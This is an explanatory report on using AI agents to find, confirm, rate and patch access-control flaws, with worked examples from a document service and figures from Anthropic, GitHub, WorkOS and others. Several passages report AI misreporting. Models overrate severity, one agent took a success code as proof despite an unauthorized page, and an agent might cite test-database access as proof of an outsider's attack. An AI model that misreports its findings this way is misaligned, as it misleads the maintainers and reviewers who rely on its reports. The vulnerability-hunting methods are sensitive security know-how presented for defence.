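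The agent, using Claude Opus 4.1, produced 984 bug reports on more than 100 popular packages. The researchers reviewed 50 and judged 56% valid and 32% both valid and worth reporting. They chose the 50 by hand, so those figures may not apply to the rest. They then had the model score every report out of 15. Of the top-scoring reports, 86% were valid and 81% were worth reporting, so ranking made the output much more useful.

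One of the invalid reports concerned a function that calculates the date of Easter. The agent assumed that Easter must fall on a Sunday, but the function returned other days for some years in the Julian calendar. The maintainers said this was intentional because the two calendar systems differ. Maaz and colleagues conclude that when code relies on an implicit assumption, only its maintainers can decide what the correct property is. Similarly, only the document service's maintainers can decide what the correct property is for its export links.

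A valid counterexample may also be unimportant. In *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, Keles (2026) describes filing more than 500 bug reports in a month and wondering whether cases that billions of people had never encountered mattered much. That doubt is reasonable for ordinary bugs but applies less to access control, because attackers deliberately try things that ordinary users never do.

### Proofs that a program can check

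A machine-checked proof removes the main weakness of an informal one because a program such as Lean or Rocq verifies every step. The author must write the proof in a formal language. These proofs used to take experts so long that they were impractical for most projects.

Models have made formal proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports work with Theorem, a formal verification company, in which Claude proved security properties covering 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries. The proofs concern the compiled code, which is what the computer runs. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for fuzzing open-source software. The proofs average roughly 750,000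 lines per entry point, which is too long for anyone to read, but if the proof checker is sound, people only need to read the statement that Claude proved.

For access control, that statement is the difficult part. Consider two possible rules for the original `accept_invitation`:

- only the person an administrator invited may join
- anyone with an invitation code that has not expired may join

The code breaks the first rule and obeys the second. A model could therefore produce a valid proof that the function is correct under the second rule, and the wrong person could still join the workspace. A checker can confirm that the proof follows from the rule, but it can't determine which rule the company wanted.

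A team can state a universal property, such as memory safety, once and try to prove it for many libraries, which makes large campaigns practical. But most access rules are what Hellerstein (2026), in *No Room for Bugs*, calls "arbitrary" properties, so someone has to write them for each application.

Proving that a system follows a rule is possible when the rule is clear. Category Labs, which develops blockchain software, proved that any transaction the network accepts can pay at least its processing fees when it runs. A violation of this rule could halt the network. The proof, which covers a model of the system, took four person-weeks in July 2025, when agents were much less useful for this work. Category Labs thinks agents could now do more than 95% of it and cut the time to under a week. An access rule of similar importance, such as one separating customers' data, might justify that effort.

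A proof about a model of the system also depends on the model being accurate. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 translated a software development kit into formal languages and produced 16 sets of fixes for bugs and timing errors. They consider the bugs real but say such a run doesn't show that the code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and what to assume. Their company sells verification services, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the invitation example supports it.

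Even a correct proof covers only part of a running system. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how Claude fuzzed a compression library that had been verified in Lean. Claude found no memory errors in the application code in 105 million executions, but it did find two bugs in parts the proofs didn't cover, one of them in the runtime that Lean programs depend on. Similarly, a proof about `download` would have to assume that `find_session` returns the right user and that the database's list of members is up to date.

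### Does the model or the harness matter more?

The same model can perform very differently depending on the software around it. Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026) divide an agent into the model, a general harness that lets it navigate and use tools, and an audit "playbook" that explains how to look for flaws. WorkOS's prompt about bindings is a playbook.

Anthropic's experiment provides strong evidence that the number of bugs found depends on the model. The researchers ran blind code review on the 21 bugs with nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5, Claude Mythos 5 found 11, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

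Some of this improvement could come from memorization, since newer models' training data may describe more of the bugs. To check, the researchers asked each model about all 21 bugs without showing it the source code. A model that can describe a bug without the code has probably memorized it. But failing to describe it doesn't rule out memorization, because seeing the code might help the model recall the fix.

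In a separate round of testing, the researchers found previously undisclosed bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler, Caliptra and the Linux eBPF verifier, so memorization can't explain those discoveries. Caliptra is an open design for the part of a chip that checks whether the chip's software is trustworthy, and the eBPF verifier checks whether small programs are safe to run inside the Linux kernel. Like an access check, both determine what to trust, but neither applies rules about which colleague may read which document.

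Niels Provos, a security engineer, argues for the harness in an article published by APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. In 1998, he committed the OpenBSD code that contained the SACK flaw. He built a workflow in which a central agent reads a journal of what other agents have tried and decides which specialist to send next, but never reads the source code. Each agent starts with an empty context window and gets what it needs from files, so a long investigation doesn't fill the window with old material.

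An early version of Provos's workflow, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the SACK flaw from the source code but didn't trigger it. Provos then confirmed the flaw using Claude Opus 4.6, with some manual steering. This is limited evidence of discovery, since he chose the code knowing that it contained the flaw. The improved workflow later provided stronger evidence by finding previously unreported flaws and other significant bugs in four widely used projects. In one of them, the open-weight model GLM 5.1 found an 18-year-old flaw.

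A run used about 10 million tokens with either Claude model, costing roughly $150 with Opus or $30 with Sonnet. GLM 5.1 needed an average of 27 million tokens, but its lower prices kept the cost near Sonnet's. A smaller version of Qwen 3.5 couldn't run the workflow, and Provos accepts that it needs a sufficiently capable model. He doesn't report running the same models without the harness, so his results don't show how much it contributed. Anthropic says that Opus 4.6 quickly found serious flaws without a special harness or prompting. The flaws Provos describes also involve memory errors, which his workflow could confirm by running the code.

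Eddie Zhang tested several tools on the same flaw, which makes the role of the harness easier to see. The flaw was in phpIPAM, a web application for managing network addresses. At the time there was no public description or patch, so the models couldn't have memorized it. According to PentesterLab, the results were:

| Tool | Did it find the flaw? |
|---|---|
| Semgrep, a static analyser | No |
| Strix, an autonomous agent, after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens | No |
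| Frontier models | Sometimes |
| A local model that reviewed the code file by file, using 120 million tokens | Every time |

Almost every model recognised the flaw when it read the right file. The simple harness succeeded because it made sure the model read that file, much as *ABSENTIA* did by going route by route. Running the model locally made this much reading affordable. At Claude Fable 5.2's input price, reading 120 million tokens would cost $960 without discounts for stored text. Zhang's harness later took less than eight hours to find a previously unknown flaw in myVesta, a server control panel, which the developers have since patched.

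However, this was only one flaw, and it was of a kind that suits file-by-file review. MITRE's *PHPIPAM Authenticated LFI* (2026) classifies it as a failure to control which file a program includes, and rates its severity as low (2.3 out of 10). Only users with access to the application's API can exploit it, and the API is off by default. The flaw belongs to the same tier as SQL injection, where a reader can often recognise the dangerous operation in one file. A file-by-file review could more easily miss a flaw like the one in WorkOS's Magic Auth. PentesterLab also doesn't report how many false alarms the harness produced.

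SRLabs, a security consultancy, found that dividing the work can help a weaker model. Given one large prompt, the local model Gemma 4 produced incomplete results and lost track of its instructions. When the researchers split the same job into six small tasks with specific files and search commands, the model produced usable findings with line numbers.

The harness for an agent that tests a running application may also have to handle logging in. PentesterLab describes a bug-hunting agent that at one point spent 80% of its tokens trying to log in. Its developers set up a separate computer to keep it logged in, and it then began to reach the broken access controls that accounted for much of its success.

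### Matching the method to the situation

The choice depends mainly on whether anyone has stated the access rule and how much of the system a tool must run or simulate to test it.

| Situation | Method to try | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has written down the access rules | Agentic code review, route by route | It did best when the model had to infer the rule |
| Developers have confirmed a rule that many functions could break | Informal proof alongside code review | The proof has to account for every function that could break the rule |
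| The rule is clear and a test copy of the service is available | Property-based testing | It can try long sequences of actions, and the team can rerun it after each change |
| A small piece of code interprets complicated input, such as a web address or login token | Fuzzing with assertions | The fuzzer can try many unusual inputs quickly |
| A short function makes a decision from a few simple values | Symbolic execution | The engine may be able to cover every case |
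| One stable component protects everything else | Machine-checked proof | The cost of writing and maintaining the proof may be worthwhile |

Budibase's test for public web addresses would suit fuzzing because it takes text and returns yes or no. Its developers could assert that only the path, not the query string, affects the answer. The Magic Auth flaw would suit code review better because finding it meant connecting separate parts of the code.

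A team with no written policy can start with code review and ask the agent to list the rules it inferred. Developers can correct that list much faster than they can review the code, and the team can then turn the corrected rules into assertions, property-based tests or statements to prove. If the budget allows only one method, Anthropic's results favour code review with the strongest model available, and Zhang's test suggests using a harness that makes the model open every relevant file.

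## Confirming that a suspected flaw is real and serious

Code review turns up many suspected flaws in access rules. Some are not real, and others are real but unimportant. Before asking developers to fix anything, a team has to establish which ones are real and how much damage each could do.

### Why a crash is better evidence than a successful response

A sanitizer such as AddressSanitizer adds checks to a program and stops it when it misuses memory. If an agent finds an input that makes AddressSanitizer report a write past the end of a block of memory, the program did make that write, even if the agent's explanation is wrong. Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found with Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were real. Carlini and colleagues also saw no false positives in their earlier work on FFmpeg, and they attribute this to AddressSanitizer.

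A sanitizer doesn't show whether a flaw is serious, though. Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old memory error in FFmpeg that was certainly real, but Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

A successful response is not enough to prove an access flaw. When an agent accepts an invitation in the document service, the reply "You have joined" indicates a flaw only if the agent is logged in as someone other than the invited person. Agents also misread responses. In tests by Yang and colleagues, one model took a success code as proof even though the page showed that the user was unauthorized.

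### Testing a suspected access flaw

WorkOS sends each finding from its scans to a separate validator. The validator rereads the code instead of relying on the excerpts in the report, because an excerpt might leave out the line that makes the code safe. It also receives a written description of the product's trust boundaries, its known protections and the risks the company has accepted.

GitHub also starts its audit with an empty context, so the model doesn't see the reasoning behind the original suspicion. In the prompt, GitHub tells the model that the suspicion is unverified and that it can conclude there is no flaw. To report a flaw, the model must cite the file and line, describe a realistic attack and state what the attacker would gain.

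WorkOS also requires that, to reject a finding, the validator name the specific protection that prevents the attack. For the invitation flaw, "users must log in first" would be a poor reason, since the wrong person can log in. The validator could instead cite a check that compares the user's verified address with the invited one, if the code had such a check.

This rule is useful because rejecting a finding is harder than confirming it. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) explains, a single execution that triggers the error confirms a warning, but dismissing the warning requires showing that no execution can trigger it. The paper tested this on 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, 40 of which were real bugs. When a model made the final decision, it dismissed between 11 and 18 of those 40.

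The paper's system, EVIDENT, uses a model only to reconstruct the code's context, and a conventional analysis then determines whether the error is possible. With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT removed 102 of the 160 false alarms. It was slightly less accurate overall than letting the model decide because it kept more false alarms, but in security work, reading an extra false report is usually better than missing a real flaw. EVIDENT also rediscovered a vulnerability that both the model-based filter and human reviewers had missed.

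After reading the code, the validator should try to reproduce the flaw. When it is safe and practical, WorkOS does this in a disposable local copy of the product, and tells the agent to use only the interfaces and permissions a real attacker would have. Without this restriction, an agent might read an invitation code directly from the test database and then claim to have proved that an outsider can use it. In the document service, the tester could give the outsider a forwarded invitation email, and the report should list having that email as a condition of the attack.

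The tester also needs a control, which is a version of the program with the suspected flaw fixed. For a known flaw, this is the developers' patched release. For a new one, the tester can add the missing check to a second copy. Suppose that an administrator has invited Ben and Carol to different workspaces:

| Action | Original code | Code that also checks the address |
|---|---|---|
| Ben accepts his own invitation | He joins | He joins |
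| Carol accepts Ben's invitation | She joins | The service refuses |
| Carol accepts her own invitation | She joins | She joins |

The middle row shows the flaw, and the other two rule out simpler explanations. If the fixed version also refused Carol's own invitation, her account might be broken, or the new check might refuse everyone. If Carol could still join Ben's workspace in the fixed version, the missing address check would not be the whole cause.

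Each attempt should start from a fresh copy because one test can spoil the next. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that was meant to test whether one user could delete another's passkey, a credential used instead of a password. The agent first deleted the passkey while logged in as the owner, which left nothing for the other user to delete.

A flaw may still exist even if a validator can't reproduce it. GitHub's researchers could confirm the Rocket.Chat password flaw only after setting up a deployment split into separate services. A validator that tested only the standard installation could easily have rejected this critical flaw. If the test copy doesn't match the conditions in the report, the correct verdict is "unconfirmed".

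### An oracle that compares the caller with the owner

A tester who knows the access rule can turn it into an oracle. Graylog gave the same response whether users created tokens for themselves or for an administrator, so an oracle for that flaw has to compare two people:

```
after each successful token creation:
    caller = the user who made the request
    owner = the user the new token belongs to
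    if owner is not caller
       and caller may not create tokens for owner:
        report a violation
```

The last condition accounts for users who are permitted to create tokens for others. The oracle should also take both identities from reliable evidence, because the agent might have logged in as the administrator by mistake and still report that it was acting as an ordinary user.

To confirm that a suspected flaw was real, Yang and colleagues passed the agent's actions through a recorder. A separate verifier used the record to determine who the caller was and who owned the token, and it reported a violation only if the application had returned a real token. The agent couldn't see the verifier, and persuasive explanations had no effect on the result.

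Different flaws leave different evidence. If a flaw lets someone read a private document, the tester can look for its contents in the response. If it lets someone delete the document, the response may contain nothing useful, so the tester has to compare the stored data before and after the request. The tester needs to monitor separately for effects outside the application, such as a message sent to another service.

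Yang and colleagues checked that each oracle reported a violation when they attacked the vulnerable version, but not before the attack or when they repeated it on the patched version. They also repeated their demonstrations with different users and objects but the same roles, to make sure the result didn't depend on a particular account. They reviewed every agent's attempts and found no case where an oracle was wrong, though they caution that this doesn't prove there were none.

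These oracles were so reliable partly because the researchers already knew the flaws. For a new flaw, the tester has to write the rule, and any mistake in it will also be in the oracle. Asking a developer to confirm the rule before treating the result as proof can help catch such mistakes.

### Why most first reports can be wrong

Reproducing a flaw takes time, and a search that seems accurate can still produce mostly false reports. This happens because flawed code is rare.

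Suppose a codebase has 10,000 functions and 20 of them contain an access flaw. An agent flags 80% of the flawed functions and mistakenly flags 2% of the sound ones:

- real reports: 20 × 0.80 = 16
- false reports: 9,980 × 0.02 ≈ 200

Only 16 of the 216 reports are real, a precision of about 7%. False reports outnumber real ones because the 2% error rate applies to the 9,980 functions without a flaw, while the 80% detection rate applies only to the 20 that have one.

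Now suppose that a validator keeps 90% of the real reports and only 5% of the false ones.

| Stage | Real reports | False reports | Precision | Flaws missed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the search | 16 | about 200 | 7% | 4 |
| After validation | 14.4 on average | about 10 | 59% | 5.6 on average |

The same result follows from the odds that a report is real, which are 16 to 200 before validation. The validator is 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18 times as likely to keep a real report as a false one, so multiplying the odds by 18 gives 288 to 200 for the reports it keeps. The probability that a kept report is real is therefore 288 ÷ 488, or 59%.

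If a person needs ten minutes for each report, validation reduces the work from 36 hours to about 4, but the validator wrongly rejects one or two real flaws.

Finding more of the flaws would raise precision less than reducing false alarms would. If the agent found all 20 flaws but still flagged 2% of the sound functions, precision would rise only to 9%. Halving the false alarm rate to 1% instead would raise it to 14%. Precision also depends on how many flaws the code contains. If the codebase had only 2 flaws instead of 20, under 1% of the initial reports would be real, so a tool that works well on neglected code may seem much worse on code that experts have already cleaned up.

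The 59% precision assumes that the validator's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. If half of the false reports came from an error that both make, and the validator kept all of those, about 105 false reports would remain and precision would be only 12%. This could easily happen if the same model does both jobs and gets wrong how a framework handles logins.

*Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes an extreme case in which more than 80 agents agreed that a cryptographic vulnerability was real, but a single test showed that it didn't exist. The paper concludes that agreement between agents shouldn't raise confidence by itself, because the agents may have learned the same mistaken assumption in training. It recommends using models from different families and testing the program.

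*Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that coding agents can remove most of the false alarms from conventional security analysers but risk suppressing real vulnerabilities. A team can estimate how often its validator rejects real flaws by occasionally checking a random sample of the rejected reports.

GitHub's figures show what filtering looks like in practice. Its system searched over 40 repositories, mostly web applications with many users, and suggested 1,003 possible flaws. The audit kept 139 of them, which came to 91 after GitHub removed duplicates. Researchers then checked all 91 by hand:

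| Researchers' verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They couldn't reproduce it | 20 | 22% |
| Low severity | 52 | 57% |
| Serious enough to report | 19 | 21% |

Of the 91 findings, 78% were real if the low-severity ones are counted. GitHub says that none of the false ones were hallucinations. They cited real code, but the model had missed something, such as another layer of authentication or a protection built into web browsers. GitHub doesn't say how many of the 864 suggestions that the audit rejected were real flaws, so these figures measure the audit's precision but not its recall.

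### How much an attacker gains

Most of the findings that GitHub's researchers rejected were real but minor. WorkOS similarly found that models were generally better at explaining how a bug works than at judging its importance. Without validation, the queue filled with reports that were technically accurate but rated far too severe.

WorkOS now asks what it calls the "capability delta", the difference between what attackers can do before using a flaw and what they can do afterwards. Here is how that might look for three possible flaws in the document service:

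| Flaw | Before the attack | After the attack | Capability delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invitation works for the wrong person | An outsider can read nothing in the workspace | The outsider can read every document in it | Large |
| An export link works after its creator leaves | A former member has only the copies they saved | They can also read later changes to one document | Smaller, but possibly serious |
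| An old administration page doesn't check who may rename a workspace, but only its administrators can reach it | An administrator can rename the workspace in settings | The administrator can rename it on the old page | None |

All three are missing checks, and a model could explain each one correctly. But the one on the old administration page doesn't let anyone do anything they couldn't already do, so fixing it can wait.

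A flaw's severity also depends on what an attacker needs to exploit it. WorkOS's early reports included "critical" flaws that required a long random identifier the attacker had no plausible way to learn. Others required control of the company's identity provider, the system that verifies its users' identities, which would already let the attacker log in as almost any user. WorkOS therefore requires each report to include the attack's preconditions and an assessment of how realistic they are.

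WorkOS improved its validator's judgments mainly by writing down its rules. When an engineer disagrees with the validator, an agent works out what went wrong and proposes a change to the prompts or the product description, and an engineer must approve the change. WorkOS has merged more than 30 of these changes and says the accumulated rules and context improved the system's judgment more than any new model did. GitHub added a severity filter that removed about half of the low-severity findings, but it also marked as minor a couple of borderline flaws that GitHub had thought worth reporting.

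### One flaw, rated critical and low

Temporal runs long multi-step jobs called workflows and keeps different groups' workflows in separate namespaces. Mythos Preview found that part of Temporal's code checked a namespace's ID but not its name, which the caller could also supply. The code then used the name to decide where to act, with the server's own privileges, so a user could interfere with workflows in another namespace. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal* (2026) reports that the model rated the flaw critical, that the finding came from reading the code, and that nobody had yet reproduced it.

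Temporal has since fixed the flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-5199* (2026) lists the flaw's severity as a low 2.3 out of 10. An attacker needed permission to write in a namespace on the same cluster and had to know or guess the IDs of the victim's workflows. The server also had to give its internal components access across namespaces. The score reflects limited damage and no exposure of private data.

The model had found a real missing binding, which gave the attacker a new ability: deleting another group's workflows. The score was low because the attack needed many conditions and was likely to do little harm. A company with easily guessed workflow IDs could reasonably rate the flaw above its official score.

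### Why the severity figures disagree

Carlini and colleagues reported much better results for Mythos Preview. Expert contractors reviewed 198 of its reports and chose the same severity as the model in 89% of cases. In 98%, they were within one level of the model's rating on a scale of low, medium, high and critical.

Later figures are less favourable. In Project Glasswing, outside firms assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Anthropic says 1,587 were valid, but only 1,094 were really high or critical. The model therefore overrated the severity of at least 31% of the valid findings, so exact agreement on severity in this larger group was at most 69%.

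Software maintainers' ratings differ even more. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% of the same findings that way. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports a comparison of the model's ratings for 27 published flaws with those of maintainers and independent scorers. The model had overstated the severity of 13 flaws and understated that of one, and only one of its eight critical ratings held up.

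The gap may have several causes. The 198 reports may have been unusually easy to rate. Anthropic was sending its most severe findings to human reviewers first, after another agent had filtered out minor bugs, and most of its work at the time concerned memory errors. The type of memory error often indicates how bad the consequences could be. The severity of an access flaw depends more on who already has which permissions and how customers set up the product, and this information may not be in the source code.

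Contractors and maintainers also had different knowledge. A contractor can confirm that a flaw would be critical under the conditions in a report, while a maintainer may know that those conditions almost never occur. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the model's rating goes on the report before any outside review. If the contractors saw that rating, it may have influenced theirs. Some maintainers may also prefer a lower rating for a flaw in their own software.

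WorkOS, by contrast, looked at logic flaws in its own product and criticized models that had no written guidance on severity. Garrity suspects that Claude's ratings came from a generic prompt and that a prompt written by a severity expert would do better, which fits WorkOS's experience. The 89% figure is therefore a poor guide for access flaws. A team should treat the model's rating as provisional until someone who knows the product has checked the preconditions.

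### How often reviewers confirm the reports

Reviewers agree more easily on whether a flaw exists than on how much it matters. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objected that nobody outside the company knew how often the model had flagged sound code as flawed. Anthropic has since published confirmation rates, and Lbath and colleagues have collected others.

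| Reports | Share confirmed |
|---|---|
| 1,752 Mythos Preview findings rated high or critical, May 2026 | 90.6% |
| 6,376 findings from Mythos Preview and other Claude models, November 2026 | 94.2% |
| Findings from Aikido Attack, a commercial agent | 96% |
| Findings on one production codebase from a published harness running DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94.5% |
| 886 reports by XBOW to bug-bounty programs | 72% |

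According to Lbath and colleagues, about 5% of the 2025 reports to curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, were confirmed, compared with 97% at the cryptography library wolfSSL. Curl's maintainer found that most reports written by language models that year were invalid, but by 2026 he described many good ones. Better models probably explain some of the improvement. Validation also matters, because sending an unchecked report takes almost no effort.

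Anthropic (2026) reports on its disclosure dashboard that 94.2% of reviewed findings were valid. Outside firms reproduce each issue and decide whether it is a real bug. A finding counts as valid even if someone had already reported it, or if the maintainers are unlikely to fix it because, for example, the code is rarely reachable. Anthropic calls the rate only one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable, though patches take longer to appear.

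The firms had reviewed only 6,376 of 37,966 candidates, or about 17%, and were prioritizing the most severe. According to Help Net Security, the software supply-chain company Echo said an earlier sample was also unlikely to be random and may have contained the best candidates. A small example from curl had much worse results. Garrity recounts that of five findings by Mythos, three were false, one was a bug with no security impact, and one was a real vulnerability.

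Garrity also doubts Anthropic's rate because the company's public ledger contained 247 withdrawn or duplicate entries and only 202 fixed ones. These counts are weak evidence of false reports, because Anthropic withdraws an entry and creates a new one when it edits the details. Some withdrawn entries may therefore describe real flaws still listed under new entries.

A bigger problem for anyone reviewing access control is that most of these findings are about other kinds of flaws. Anthropic's dashboard lists about 90 public CVE records (entries in the standard catalogue of known flaws). Most are memory errors, and only five are labelled as authentication bypass or broken authorization. GitHub's 78% is probably a better guide to access flaws, but it comes from only 91 findings and from GPT-5-series models that newer models have since surpassed.

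## Reporting and fixing what is found

A confirmed flaw remains a risk until someone changes the code and users start running the new version. Reviewers who work on their own company's product may be able to make the change themselves. If the software belongs to someone else, they have to convince its maintainers to fix it, and those maintainers may be volunteers with hundreds of other reports to read.

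### What a usable report contains

eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* describes the work that a person still does on each finding from Claude Mythos Preview. They reproduce the flaw, rate its severity, check whether a fix already exists and give the maintainers enough detail to repair the code safely. A report on the document service's invitation flaw might contain:

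| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| The flaw in plain words | Anyone who is logged in can accept an invitation meant for someone else |
| Preconditions | The attacker has an account and a copy of an invitation email that has not expired |
| What the attacker gains | They join the workspace and can read every document in it |
| Root cause | `accept_invitation` never compares the user's verified address with the invited one |
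| Evidence | Carol joined with Ben's invitation on a fresh test copy, but not after the tester added the comparison |
| Proposed fix | Compare the addresses, and make the same change to the separate sign-up page |
| Question for the maintainers | Do you ever intend people to forward invitations? |

Knowing an attack's preconditions and what the attacker gains lets maintainers judge the urgency for themselves, which is useful because models often overrate severity. Maintainers also need to know the root cause so that they don't fix only the symptom. For example, a maintainer who read only that Carol had used Ben's invitation might make each invitation work once, but Carol could still join if she used it before Ben did.

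Lbath and colleagues advise people who use language models to search for flaws to send only reports they have confirmed, to propose a fix with each one, and to publish how many targets and reports their results come from. They say they inferred this advice from their findings and that nobody has tested it. Two bug-bounty programs now require proof with every report, but nobody has measured whether that has helped.

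### Why the fix belongs in the shared check

The quickest way to fix the document service's export links is to require a login on that route and copy the membership check from `download` into `export`. This closes the known gap, but the next developer who adds a route has to remember the check too, and someone may later change the rule in one copy and not the other.

A better repair puts the check where every route must pass through it:

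```
read_for(user, doc_id):
    doc = load_document(doc_id)
    if user is not in doc.workspace.members: stop
    return read_file(doc)
```

Both `download` and `export` then call `read_for`, which is the only code allowed to call `read_file`. The team can enforce this with a static analysis rule that rejects any new call to `read_file` outside `read_for`. A developer who forgets to check membership will get an error instead of creating a flaw.

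Some code, such as a nightly backup, has a legitimate reason to read files without a logged-in user. The backup should have its own service account, with permissions that `read_for` checks as it does for any other account. If `read_for` had an option to skip the check, any route could use it.

A change to a shared check also affects everything that depends on it. Here, people would no longer be able to open export links without logging in, so the maintainers have to decide whether the access rule matters more than the feature.

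The team should then look for other places where the service treats a link created in the past as proof of permission today. Searching for calls to `read_file` finds other routes that send whole files, but calendar feeds, shared previews and scheduled emails could have the same flaw without calling `read_file`. An agent can search for these if its prompt describes the cause and not just the function name. Rubrik, a data-protection company, took a similar approach when it scanned its own code with Mythos Preview. According to SC Media's *Rubrik rebuilds code review pipeline after AI model finds numerous security flaws* (2026), the first scans covered entire repositories, and later ones concentrated on patterns that the first had found.

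Older releases may also need the fix. Adapting it to them, called backporting, suits agents fairly well because the correct change already exists. Lbath and colleagues report that Linux kernel maintainers merged all the backports that an agent called PortGPT submitted.

### How a patch can pass its tests and still be wrong

Suppose an agent tries to keep export links working without a login. Its patch refuses a link if the member who created it has since left the workspace. The patch blocks the original attack and passes all the existing tests, but it checks the wrong person.

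| Situation | Patch that checks the link's creator | Patch that checks the person opening the link |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, a current member, opens her link | She gets the file | She gets the file |
| Ana leaves and then opens her link | The service refuses | The service refuses |
| Ana is still a member, but an outsider opens her link | The outsider gets the file | The service refuses |
| Ana has left, and Ben, a current member, opens her link | The service refuses | He gets the file |

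A test based on the report would cover only the first two rows, where the patches behave identically. In the third row, the agent's patch leaves part of the flaw open, and in the fourth it locks out someone who should have access. To write tests for the last two rows, the tester has to start from the rule that only current members may download documents, not from the attack in the report.

Lbath and colleagues count a patch as correct only if it removes the root cause without breaking the software. They treat passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient. They also cite a 2017 study by Li and Paxson in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes written by people failed to remove the vulnerability completely.

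There is less evidence on how well agents fix flaws than on how well they find them. On a benchmark of real, publicly known flaws, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 81% to 84%, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80%. OpenAI's Defense Factory, a system that writes and checks patches for its partners, rolled back only 0.53% of its fixes. This is good evidence that the fixes rarely broke anything, but weaker evidence that they closed the flaws. Developers usually roll back a change because something has stopped working, and a patch that still lets an outsider download a private document causes no visible problem.

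A second model can review the patch, but it will make mistakes too. In another benchmark that Lbath and colleagues cite, a model's verdicts on fixes agreed with a careful human reading in 85% of cases. The second model should receive the access rule along with the patch and try new attacks, such as forwarding the link, as well as the old one. For access flaws, a person who knows the product should also confirm the rule.

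### How many reports lead to a fix

In a November 2026 review, Lbath and colleagues, some of whom work at NIST, compared how often different programmes' reports led to fixes. They found a large gap between curated reports, which finders select and send in small numbers, and bulk reports.

| Programme | How it reports | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service | Built into the project's own workflow | 23,907 | 71% |
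| Project Zero, a team of Google researchers | Curated | 376 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, Google's agent | Curated | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain, an automated system | Curated | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot, which fuzzes the Linux kernel | Bulk | 8,387 | 26% |
| Anthropic, after an outside firm's review | Bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet, run by OpenAI and Trail of Bits | Bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| XBOW on HackerOne | Bulk | 1,060 | 12% |
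| Anthropic, sent directly | Bulk | 3,216 | 5% |

Outside maintainers fixed 58% to 94% of curated reports but only 5% to 26% of bulk ones. Lbath and colleagues caution that the programmes differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of their reports, so how finders send reports can't explain the whole difference. Age alone could matter a great deal. Project Zero's figure covers fixes made by February 2022 for reports from 2019 to 2021, while the totals for Anthropic and Patch the Planet run to November 2026 and may include reports that had just arrived.

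Syzbot's rate of 26% predates the use of language models in this work, so low rates are not unique to them. Human review doesn't guarantee a fix either. In the programme that OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes, security engineers review findings first to reduce the burden on maintainers, but the rate is still 24%. However, maintainers merged 69% of the programme's patches. Sending a patch probably helps, though the engineers may have written patches for the flaws that were easiest to fix.

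Companies that search their own code avoid much of this problem. Three vendors reported shipping many times more fixes after they did so, so Lbath and colleagues think language models help most when the people who search the code can also fix it.

### How curl's maintainer changed his mind

Daniel Stenberg, curl's maintainer, has written about AI-generated reports since they became a problem for the project. In July 2025 he published *Death by a thousand slops* ("slop" is a common term for careless AI output). Most reports were invalid at the time, but he still had to read them before he could reject them. In January 2026 he wrote *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, about the programme that had paid people for reports.

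By October 2026 his complaint had changed. Lbath and colleagues cite his October 22 post, *"ignore the slop"*, for describing a high volume of high-quality reports. On October 20, in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, he had described the flaws as mostly of low or medium severity.

Stenberg's experience shows that better reports don't necessarily mean less work, though it covers only one project, which experts had already examined closely. A maintainer can reject a false report and move on, but a real flaw needs a patch, tests and a release even if it is minor. eWeek reports that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its disclosures because they needed more time to respond.

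### Backlogs at Microsoft and Rubrik

Large companies have backlogs too. ProPublica obtained slides and viewed a recording from a mid-May 2026 meeting at which Microsoft engineers discussed what Mythos Preview had found in their code. In April alone, the model found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software. Most of the hundreds of critical and important flaws it had found across Microsoft's popular products were still unpatched. A manager said engineers were in "a mad dash" to catch up before the rest of the world had similar models, which they expected by May 31.

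The SharePoint team planned to fix critical flaws first, important ones in August, and then about 300 moderate ones. The documents ProPublica reviewed did not mention low-severity flaws. On July 14, Microsoft released patches for more than 600 flaws across its products, a record, and only seven of them were of low or moderate severity.

Fixing the worst flaws first is sensible when engineers can't fix everything, but an attacker may be able to combine several minor ones. Vinh Nguyen, who advises Anthropic and was formerly chief AI officer at the US National Security Agency, told ProPublica that four low-level flaws chained together can be as serious as one severe flaw. Microsoft replied that its risk assessments have long taken chaining into account.

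Access flaws combine easily because one flaw can give an attacker what they need to exploit another. Suppose a route in the document service lets outsiders delete a document, but only if they know its long random ID. A team might reasonably rate that flaw as low severity. If a second minor flaw reveals those IDs in search results, anyone can delete the documents. A team that records the preconditions for exploiting each unfixed flaw can check whether a new finding satisfies any of them.

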